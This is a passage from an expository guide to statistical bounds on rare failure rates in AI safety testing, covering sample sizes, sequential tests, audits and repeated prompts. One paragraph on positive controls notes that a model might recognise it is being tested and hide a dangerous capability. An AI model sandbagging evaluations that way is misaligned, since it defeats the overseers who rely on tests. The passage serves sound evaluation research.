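A two-sided interval can miss in either direction, so the exact method splits α between the two ends. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and a 90% interval allows 5%. A one-sided 95% bound also allows 5%, so it equals the corresponding end of a 90% interval. For 4 failures in 328 trials, the one-sided 95% bounds of 0.42% and 2.8% are the ends of the 90% interval. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, but the two together have only 90%.

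People often mislabel 3/*n*. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system* describes it as the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval. That limit is actually about 3.7/*n*, so 3/*n* is almost a fifth too low. The drug-safety review calls 3/*n* the upper limit of "the 95% confidence interval" without saying whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same exact formula and correctly labels it one-sided.

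The opposite mistake is to compute a two-sided 95% interval, as statistical software often does by default, and quote its upper end as a 95% bound. After 520 clean trials this gives 0.71% instead of 0.57%. The claim is still true, since it has 97.5% confidence, but the tester would need 23% more clean trials to reach the 0.57% that the data already supported. Computing a 90% interval and quoting its upper end avoids this.

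*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports with 95% confidence that the language model Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The paper describes its usual method as a two-sided exact interval. If the 24% is the lower end of such an interval, the claim has 97.5% confidence rather than 95%.

### Other methods for the same result

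Different methods give very different upper bounds for the same 520 failure-free trials. As a check on each bound, the last column below shows how often 520 trials would produce no failures if the true rate equaled the bound. For a bound with 95% confidence, this should be no more than 5%.

| Method | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean test at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.57% | 5% |
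| Hoeffding | 5.4% | Less than one in a trillion |
| Wilson | 0.52% | 6.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.57% | 5% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.37% | 15% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 100% |

Hoeffding's bound adds a fixed allowance to the observed rate $\hat p$:

$$p_U=\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution. The allowance it adds to the observed rate must therefore be large enough for the most variable scores possible, which are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Near a failure rate of 50%, the allowance is only about one and a half times what the normal approximation gives. Near zero, where outcomes hardly vary, it is far larger than necessary. Because it shrinks only with the square root of *n*, getting it down to 0.57% would take about 45,000 trials without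 a failure.

Hoeffding's bound is therefore a poor choice for counts of failures, but it is useful for graded scores, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1, where the binomial model doesn't apply. GS and colleagues use exact bounds for failures and Hoeffding's for rewards.

The normal approximation has the opposite problem. It treats the observed rate as if it came from a bell curve and estimates the width of the curve from the data:

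$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound. If there are no failures, $\hat p$ is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warned emergency doctors that the common approximate methods can't handle a study without adverse events. A few failures don't fix the approximation either. For 4 failures in 328 trials it gives an upper bound of 2.2% instead of 2.8%, and a system with a true rate of 2.2% would produce four or fewer failures 15% of the time.

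### The case against normal error bars

Error bars on language-model benchmarks still usually come from the normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that many evaluations are now too small for the approximation. Expert-written tasks are expensive, so a specialised benchmark may have only tens or hundreds of them. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, the normal error bars had zero width for some models and extended beyond 0% or 100% for others.

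To measure how often the intervals are wrong, Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations in which they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated the process five times. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson's method and a Bayesian method with a uniform prior came close to 95% at every size.

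The drop from 95% to 92.5% is an average over success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, most of which are far from the extremes. It understates the problem for safety tests, which mostly deal with failure rates close to zero. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has a 59% chance of completing 520 trials without a failure, and whenever it does, the normal interval is just the point 0%. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 41% of the time.

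The "few hundred datapoints" in the paper's full title is therefore not a safe minimum for rare failures. With 5,000 trials and a true rate of one in 10,000, 61% of tests would find no failures and again produce an interval with no width. Bowyer and colleagues don't claim a fixed cutoff. They accept that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large samples, so testers needn't guess whether a sample is large enough.

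The simulation favored the Bayesian method, which assumed that all rates were equally likely, because the true rates were drawn that way. To check whether this mattered, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, including ones in which models mostly do well or mostly do badly. The Bayesian intervals then lost some accuracy but generally did no worse than the normal ones.

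Bowyer and colleagues also advise against the exact method, because its intervals are wider than necessary on average. They prefer Wilson's method, which uses the same bell curve but calculates its width at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate. For a test with no failures, Wilson's upper bound is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or 0.52% for 520 trials.

They disagree here with Scholz, who prefers the exact bounds for rare accidents. Wilson's method seems the better choice for error bars on a chart of benchmark scores, since a reader of many scores wants coverage close to 95% on average. A safety claim usually rests on a single bound, with a stated coverage of at least 95%. If the true rate is just above 0.52%, Wilson's bound falls short of that coverage, because 6.7% of tests would produce a bound that is too low. The exact bound provides the stated coverage and is less than 0.06 percentage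 points higher.

### Bayesian bounds and the choice of prior

Given the data and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below a 95% Bayesian upper bound. Many people wrongly interpret a confidence bound this way. The Bayesian bound is simple to calculate if the prior is a beta distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) after *k* failures in *n* trials, and the upper bound is the 95th percentile of that distribution. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries as much information as *a* failures in *a* + *b* earlier trials.

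Testers who want to assume as little as possible commonly use one of two priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. With 4 failures in 328 trials, the two priors give similar upper bounds, 2.8% and 2.6%. With no failures in 520 trials, the bounds are 0.57% and 0.37%.

They differ so much in the second case because the data add nothing to the first parameter when *k* is zero, so it stays at 1 or 0.5 however large the test is. The Jeffreys prior concentrates probability near 0% and near 100%, and a clean test removes only the concentration near 100%. Winkler and colleagues show that priors with an even smaller *a* can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero, and they conclude that none of these priors can be considered neutral after a clean result.

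The 15% in the table is consistent with the Jeffreys bound's 95%, which is a probability averaged over possible failure rates, weighted by the prior. The prior gives a lot of weight to very low rates, and someone who finds those rates less plausible has no reason to accept 0.37%.

Winkler and colleagues prefer priors based on real knowledge. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in 15 of every 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's risk. They chose a prior with the old agent's risk as its average and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. Adding the data from the 167 patients lowered the upper bound to 0.11%.

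Most of that reduction comes from the prior. A Beta(1, *b*) prior has the same effect on the bound after a clean test as *b* extra clean trials. A developer who uses Beta(1, 1000), perhaps because an earlier model did well, can report a failure rate of at most 0.20% after 520 clean trials. That may be reasonable if the two models are very similar. But a regulator trying to find out whether the new model is as safe as the old one can't accept a figure that assumes it is, and can't detect the assumption unless the developer publishes the prior along with the counts.

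The exact upper bound avoids this dispute by erring in the other direction. It equals the Bayesian bound for a Beta(1, 0) prior, which concentrates its weight at a failure rate of 100%, so a sceptical reader is unlikely to find it too generous to the developer.

Winkler and colleagues warn, however, that a cautious bound can understate a risk when it is used in a later calculation. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. One baby in 250,000 has the disorder, and the test detects nearly all of them. If the false-positive rate is set at the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000, the probability that the baby is ill is about 2%. With their average estimate of 1/14,000, it is about 5%. The higher false-positive rate makes the illness seem less likely, so the parents would have more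 reason to worry than the 2% figure suggests.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Very small samples are common when each trial is expensive. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but gives no confidence interval.

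A completed attack counts as a failure, so *k* is 3 and *n* is 10. If the true rate were 8.7%, 5% of sets of ten attempts would have three or more completions. If it were 61%, 5% of sets would have three or fewer. The result therefore supports "at least 8.7%" or "at most 61%", each at 95% confidence. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 6.7% to 65%.

Ten attempts are enough for some decisions. A company that couldn't tolerate a completion rate of 5% can conclude that the true rate is higher, since a 5% rate would produce three or more completions only 1.2% of the time. A company with a threshold of 10% can't conclude that the rate exceeds its threshold, because a 10% rate would produce three or more completions 7% of the time.

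Both bounds are specific to this network and to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. AISI expects models to do better with a higher limit. If they do, the lower bound of 8.7% would still hold, but the upper bound of 61% might not. The network also had no active defenders, so both figures are poor guides to well-defended systems.

AISI also counted the steps the model completed, an average of 22 out of 32. The binomial formulas don't apply to a score like this, but Hoeffding's does. With only ten attempts, it gives a valid but not very informative lower bound of 9.6 steps. AISI's chart shows the range from the worst attempt to the best, not a confidence interval, which would generally get narrower with more attempts, while the range can only widen.

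A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The exact bounds for that result are 30% and 85%, a range that overlaps heavily with the earlier version's 8.7% to 61%. If the two versions were equally good and completed nine of the 20 attempts between them, the newer one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. The Bayesian comparison that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, with uniform priors, gives a 90% probability that the newer version has the higher completion rate. An improvement is therefore likely, but these 20 attempts don't establish it at the 95% level.

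## Deciding how many trials to run and when to stop

A tester can often avoid an inconclusive result by calculating beforehand how many trials the claim needs. Suppose a company wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is at most 0.1%. If the plan allows no failures, the test needs enough trials that a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass at most 5% of the time. Solving $0.999^n = 0.05$ and rounding up gives 2,995 trials.

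The plan can also allow some failures if the tester runs more trials. The claim needs about 4,740 trials if one failure is allowed and about 6,290 if two are. The exact upper bound is 0.1% in each case, so all three plans support the same claim.

Publicly available safety tests are often smaller than this. The largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a model with a 0.1% failure rate would complete it without a failure 12% of the time. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 trials needed for a 1% threshold.

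### The chance that a safe model fails

The confidence level limits the chance that a model with a failure rate at or above the threshold will pass. Power is the probability that a model with a given acceptable failure rate will pass, and it can be very low even when the confidence level is high.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% |
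|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99.9% |

A model with half the permitted failure rate would average 1.5 failures in 2,995 trials, so it would fail the zero-failure test 78% of the time. A model with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about a quarter of the time.

The best plan depends on the failure rate the developer expects. If it expects 0.01%, allowing one failure is worthwhile, because 58% more trials reduce the chance that the model fails the test despite meeting the claimed rate from 26% to 8%. If it expects 0.05%, it needs over six times as many trials as in the zero-failure test to have a good chance of passing. At 0.08%, it needs roughly 140,000 trials. A developer who can't run that many has to make the model safer or claim a higher rate.

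A test can also be too small to compare models reliably. Kaur estimates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another half as often, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect the difference only 23% of the time.

### How much a clean result is worth

The chances of passing also determine how much a clean result should change someone's mind. A model with a 0.05% failure rate passes the zero-failure test 22% of the time, and a model with a 0.1% rate passes 5% of the time. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by the ratio of these chances, about 4.5, which is called the likelihood ratio.

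Kaur uses likelihood ratios to define the evidential ceiling of a test, which is the largest factor by which one result could change the odds that a model is unsafe, given the number of trials the tester can afford. With a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence of safety. If $p_u$ is the unacceptable failure rate and $p_s$ the acceptable one, a clean result in *n* trials multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

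$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

The closer this is to 1, the less anyone learns from the result. The table below converts Kaur's figures for a test of 520 prompts from bits to odds, with the acceptable rate always half the unacceptable one.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 trials | One failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
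| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.003 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.99 to 1 for the higher rate |

If one model fails twice as often as another but failures are very rare for both, both would almost certainly pass, so a test with no failures hardly favours either. The model that fails more often is about twice as likely to produce a single failure, so the likelihood ratio for that result approaches 2 to 1 as failures become rarer, for any fixed number of trials.

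Kaur uses "crossing rate" for the rate at which a clean result and a single failure are equally informative. When the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, the crossing rate is about $(\ln 2)/n$, or 0.13% for 520 trials. If the unacceptable rate is higher than this, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. For 100,000 trials the crossing rate falls to 0.0007%, so clean results from larger tests are worth citing for rarer failures.

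The same formula gives the lowest unacceptable rate for which a clean result can be informative. To change the odds by a factor *f* with at most *N* trials, the unacceptable rate has to be above roughly $2(\ln f)/N$. With 100,000 trials, a clean result can't change the odds by even a factor of two if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 uses. Kaur concludes that when the rate is below this limit, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

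The limit depends on the rates being compared. It is twice as high when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate as when the acceptable rate is zero, because closer rates are harder to tell apart. The limit applies to the rate under one scoring rule. A stricter rule may raise the rate above the limit, but the result then covers a broader class of outputs.

### How much evidence a release needs

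The required factor follows from Kaur's rule that a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to *L*, the ratio of the costs of the two possible mistakes. If those odds were $O_0$ before the test, a clean result is enough when

$$\Lambda_0 \le \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

The regulator who sets *L* at 100 and starts from even odds needs a factor of 100. With the acceptable rate again at half the unacceptable one, reaching that factor takes 915 clean trials for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

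Changing the prior odds can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If the regulator thinks a safe model is nine times as likely as an unsafe one, a factor of 11 is enough, and the 9,204 trials fall to about 4,800. At prior odds of 100 to 1 in favour of safety, the rule would permit release without any test. A developer who is confident in its model will therefore ask for less evidence than a sceptical regulator will. The formula can't determine whose prior odds are right, but both have to state their odds to use it, which makes the disagreement explicit.

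### Better procedures and positive controls

Running more prompts is often an inefficient way to get more evidence. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-team campaign that gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since $(1-0.9)/(1-0.1)$ is one ninth. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 trials without a failure to lower the odds as much, if unsafe models fail 0.1% of the time and safe ones 0.05%.

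A procedure can have a high success rate and still not be useful. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones fails against 10% and 15% of them, so a failure is only weak evidence of safety. Five such failures would lower the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 7.6, less than a single failed campaign of the first kind would. If the two success rates are equal, no number of failed campaigns is evidence of safety.

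To find out how often a procedure succeeds against unsafe models, a red team needs a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous capability. If the team can't get the control to misbehave, its failure with the new model is very little evidence that the new model is safe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

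A positive control needs enough trials. Ten successes in ten campaigns against the control show, at 95% confidence, only that the procedure's success rate against it is at least 74%. At that rate, if the procedure also succeeds against 10% of safe models, a failed campaign against the new model should lower the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of about 3.5, not nine. The 10% rate is harder to measure because the tester would need models known to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for it, which understates the evidence from a failed campaign.

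The control may also be easier to catch than the new model. If the new model recognises that it is being tested and hides the capability, the success rate on the control overstates how well the procedure works on the new model. Repeating the test may not help much in that case, because even a thousand clean responses may show little more than that the model behaves well in tests.

### Why testers can't stop whenever they like

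Trials cost money, so testers often look at the results as they come in and stop once the answer seems clear. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary bound's stated coverage is guaranteed only when the number of trials is fixed in advance, and may be lost if the results determine when testing stops.

Suppose a tester recalculates the exact upper bound after every trial and passes the model as soon as the bound reaches 0.1%. If the true failure rate is exactly 0.1%, the model has a 5% chance of passing at trial 2,995 with no failures. It can still pass at about trial 4,740 with one failure, which raises the total chance of wrongly passing to 7.6%, or at about trial 6,290 with two, which raises it to 9.4%. After 12,000 trials, the total chance is about 14%.

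*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) says that a tester who never stops extending a test is usually certain to get a wrong result eventually, and that the data alone may not reveal that the test was extended. A report of one failure in 4,742 trials looks the same whether the tester planned 4,742 trials or extended a failed test of 2,995, so the tester has to report how they decided to stop.

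The error can grow faster in other kinds of test. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated experiments with no real effect and checked the results continuously. After 10,000 observations, false alarms were more than twice as common as intended under every stopping policy it examined. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) warns robot researchers, who may run only 10 or 50 trials, that adding trials to a finished test can also increase false alarms, even when nobody means to cheat.

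### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester chooses an unsafe rate and a safe rate, such as 0.1% and 0.05%, and updates the odds in favour of the safe rate each time. Each trial without a failure raises the odds by about 0.05%, and each failure halves them.

The tester passes the model when the odds have risen by a certain factor and fails it when they have fallen by another. If α is the accepted chance of passing a model with the unsafe rate, and β the accepted chance of failing a model with the safe rate, the two limits are approximately

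$$\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With α at 5% and β at 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21. A model with no failures passes after about 5,540 trials, and each failure adds about 1,390 more. Three failures early in the test are enough to fail the model.

Wald's approximations give an average of about 12,400 trials if the true rate is 0.05% and 6,900 if it is 0.1%. The fixed plan with similar error rates takes 19,440. An individual test can still run longer than the fixed plan, so a tester with a limited budget needs to set a maximum number of trials in advance and allow for it in the calculation.

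Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply Wald's test to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They report that when the model does lack the capability, the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average, without weakening the guarantees. The reduction in the example above is 36%. Both figures are averages, so a tester can't rely on them to cut a planned test by 40% and keep the same claim.

### Tests that remain valid at any time

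Newer methods let the tester stop for any reason, including running out of money. One can understand them as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets before each trial that the failure rate is 0.01% rather than 0.1%. A trial without a failure increases the imaginary money by about 0.09%, and a failure divides it by ten.

If the true rate is 0.1% or higher, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the tester ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the results as often as they like and pass the model once the money reaches 20 units. That takes about 3,330 trials with no failures (11% more than the corresponding fixed plan), about 5,880 with one failure (24% more) and about 8,440 with two (34% more).

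The choice of bet also affects whether an acceptable model passes. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, a tester who bets on 0.01% will tend to lose money and may never pass the model. Some methods avoid this by using earlier trials to learn which rate to bet on.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals, producing a new one after each trial. With 95% confidence, all of the intervals contain the true rate, so the tester can stop at any point and report the current one. They have to be wider than ordinary intervals, but *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives a method that keeps them less than twice as wide as the usual approximate ones over a very large range of sample sizes.

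The wider intervals reduce power. In an example from *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022), an ordinary test with 2,676 observations has 95% power, while the anytime-valid test has 73% at that sample size. The anytime-valid test reaches the same power if it can collect more observations, and it often finishes much sooner when the real effect is larger than the experimenters planned for. It is therefore most useful when experimenters have little idea of the failure rate beforehand.

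Some confidence sequences are far too wide for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which extends this far on either side of the observed rate after *n* trials:

$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\log_2(2n)/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where δ is the accepted risk of error. The tester stops as soon as the whole interval is on one side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1% and δ at 5%, that would take about 3.4 million trials without a failure. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, test conventional software with a sequence that adapts to how much the outcomes vary, which makes it better suited to rare failures.

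Stopping at a target precision can save many trials, but the target has to suit the claim. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI program that stops running trials once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. In nine experiments with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

However, the target width in those experiments was five percentage points, which is too wide for testing a threshold of 0.1%. If the measured success rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, to avoid missing rare successes at a dangerous task. That still allows an interval one percentage point wide. None of the nine experiments had a success rate below 1%, though Pilditch checked the safeguard separately. The Bayesian interval also doesn't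 limit how often a tester who stops this way will wrongly pass a model.

### Audits that search for failures

Red teams choose each case based on earlier results and also decide when to stop, so the failures they find don't give an average failure rate. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) study what such a search can establish, often from as few as 10 to 50 cases.

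The audit tests two opposed hypotheses. The model's null hypothesis is that every sufficiently large group of inputs meets a minimum standard, such as 83% correct answers. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's search will find a group below that standard within a budget of *m* cases and stay with failing groups from then on. Rejecting the model's hypothesis shows that the model has a weak spot, while rejecting the auditor's shows that the model has passed this particular audit.

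The auditor tests each hypothesis by betting. If the auditor bets that the model gets only 63% of answers right in the groups under suspicion, each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by about 2.2 and each right answer multiplies it by 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row are then enough to reach 20 and reject the model's hypothesis. The auditor can switch groups between cases because, if every group meets the standard, no sequence of groups makes the bets profitable on average.

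A model can't pass before case *m*. Zhou and colleagues prove that until then, no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than chance, because the search might still find a failing group at the last moment. From case *m* onwards, the auditor places a second series of bets that the model meets the standard. If the auditor bets that 93% of answers are correct, 27 correct answers in a row would be enough to pass. A larger *m* makes the audit more demanding, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger *m* where the risks are high or the failures affect few inputs.

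The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor can test them together without correcting for having run two tests. But if the model fails on some group and the auditor isn't good enough to find it, both hypotheses are false and the model passes the audit anyway. Passing shows that there are no failing groups only if the search is certain to find any such group eventually and the budget is large enough.

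Zhou and colleagues tried this on a set of hard science questions by simulating a model that did worse in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could often detect it within 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often missed it and passed the model. In a second experiment, a system for extracting social information from medical notes agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but 58% in its worst category. An auditor that learned from earlier cases came to concentrate on the categories with low agreement, although it didn't know at the start which they were.

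These results concern common failures. In the medical test, a group counted as a weak spot if it made up at least 5% of inputs and more than 17% of its answers were wrong. Twenty cases can reveal a problem of that size, but they can't support a claim about a failure rate of 0.1%, however the auditor chooses them.

### Testing many kinds of failure at once

Suppose a company tests 20 categories of harm separately, each with 2,995 trials and a threshold of 0.1%. If the true failure rate is exactly 0.1% in every category, each has a 5% chance of passing, so on average one will pass by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. A company that published only the categories that passed could easily publish a false claim.

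The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of error by the number of claims. With 20 categories, each claim gets a risk of 0.25% instead of 5%, which raises the number of clean trials required per category from 2,995 to 5,989. We can then be at least 95% confident that all 20 claims are true, even if results in different categories depend on one another. Doubling the trials is a fairly small increase for 20 claims, although the total is now about 120,000.

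The company doesn't need this correction if it will release the model only when every category passes. A model with an unacceptable rate in even one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The bigger problem is power. A model with a failure rate of 0.01% in every category, a tenth of the threshold, would pass all 20 zero-failure tests only one time in 400. Allowing up to three failures in about 7,750 trials per category would raise its chance of passing to about 85%, but would require 155,000 trials in total.

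Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive both the Bonferroni correction and Simes's method, a less strict correction that combines evidence from several categories, for testing several capabilities at once. For each category, the tester calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true, then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. With 20 categories, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if the first is at most 0.25%, or the second at most 0.5%, or the third at most 0.75%, and so on.

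Suppose a critic runs 1,000 trials in each of 20 categories and finds five failures in each of two categories. If a category's true failure rate were at the threshold of 0.1%, five or more failures would occur about 0.4% of the time. That is above Bonferroni's limit of 0.25%, so the critic can't show that either category exceeds the threshold. Simes's method has a limit of 0.5% for the second-smallest probability, which is also about 0.4% here, so the critic can conclude that at least one of the 20 categories exceeds the threshold.

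The method doesn't identify the category, and unlike Bonferroni's it can be invalid if the results depend on one another in certain ways. It is also less useful to the developer, because applied to evidence of safety it would show only that at least one of the 20 categories is below the threshold, which isn't enough to justify a release.

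## Correcting for repeated prompts and imperfect graders

The exact bound assumes that trials are independent and that the grader counts the failures correctly. Testers often break the first assumption by sampling several responses to each prompt, and the second by using a language model as the grader.

### Per-prompt and per-response rates

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 prompts, samples 50 responses to each and finds no failures. If all 5,000 responses are independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.06%. If each prompt either always or never fails, the other 49 responses to each prompt add no information. The tester then has only 100 trials, and the bound is 2.95%, about fifty times as high.

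The lower figure, 0.06%, is right if the claim covers only those 100 prompts. The model generates each response afresh, so 5,000 clean responses bound the average failure rate on those prompts, even if some are more dangerous than others. But if the claim covers a wider population of prompts, the tester has sampled only 100 of them, and 0.06% may be far too low.

The tester also has to choose between two rates. The per-response rate is the chance that one response to a randomly drawn prompt fails. The per-prompt rate is the share of prompts that produce at least one failure in a stated number of responses. It rises with that number, as in the earlier example of 392 attempts at each request. The per-response rate matters more for users who ask once, but attackers can keep trying, so the per-prompt rate matters more for them.

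The per-response rate can't exceed the per-prompt rate, because every failed response makes its prompt count as failed. A tester who knows nothing about how responses to the same prompt are related can therefore claim "at most 2.95%" for both rates. Sending 5,000 different prompts once each would have supported a bound of 0.06% for the wider population without any assumption about repeats. Repeated sampling makes sense mainly when good prompts are hard to write, or when the tester wants to know how much responses to the same prompt vary.

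### The design effect and the beta-binomial model

Most real cases lie between the two extremes. The usual measure is the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which here is the correlation between the outcomes of two responses to the same prompt. It is 0 if all prompts have the same failure rate and 1 if each prompt always or never fails. With *m* responses per prompt, the design effect is

$$\text{DEFF} = 1+(m-1)\rho,$$

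and dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size. With 50 responses per prompt and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so 5,000 responses are worth about 847 independent ones.

The formula also applies to different prompts written from the same template. Kaur notes that benchmark authors often write prompts in such families. If each family has 25 prompts and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

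Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula. The formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and the effective sample size is usually not a whole number. The upper bound also depends on the probability that a test has no failures, which can't be determined from the design effect alone because the design effect describes only how much the measured rate varies from test to test.

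The beta-binomial model describes the dependence directly. It assumes that each prompt has its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. The average failure rate is then $p = a/(a+b)$, the correlation is $\rho = 1/(a+b+1)$, and the chance that a prompt produces no failure in *m* responses is

$$P_0=\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}.$$

For 100 prompts, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which $P_0^{100}$ equals 5%. The table compares this bound with the shortcut when each prompt gets 50 responses and none fail.

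| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from the exact formula with that size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 0.01 | 3,356 | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 847 | 0.35% | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | 196 | 1.5% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

In this example the shortcut is too cautious, by about a factor of two in the middle of the range. But the beta-binomial bound also depends on an assumption. If most prompts never fail and a few fail about 10% of the time, the correlation is again about 0.1, but the upper bound is 0.30% instead of 0.17%.

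A test with no failures also gives no information about ρ, because all the outcomes are the same. The tester has to take ρ from an earlier test or assume an upper limit for it. Unless the tester has good reason to believe ρ is small, 2.95% is the only one of these bounds that is safe to publish for the wider population.

### What the Claude 2 figures can support

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports 4 failures in 328 prompts, and it shows how failure rates per prompt and per response get mixed up. If a prompt counted as a failure when at least one of its five responses was harmful, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

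The per-prompt upper bound of 2.8% also holds for the per-response rate, but the lower bound falls from 0.42% to 0.08% because as few as one in five responses to a failing prompt may be harmful. Kaur points out that the card does describe the dependence in words, by stating that about half of the sampled responses went wrong in one of the four cases. Publishing the number of harmful responses to each prompt would have let readers estimate both rates and ρ.

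### What repeated sampling has found

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used repeated sampling to look for failures that a few responses per prompt would miss. Broadwater ran 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, on four older models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. A conventional test took three responses per prompt at temperature zero. The deeper test took 100 responses per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

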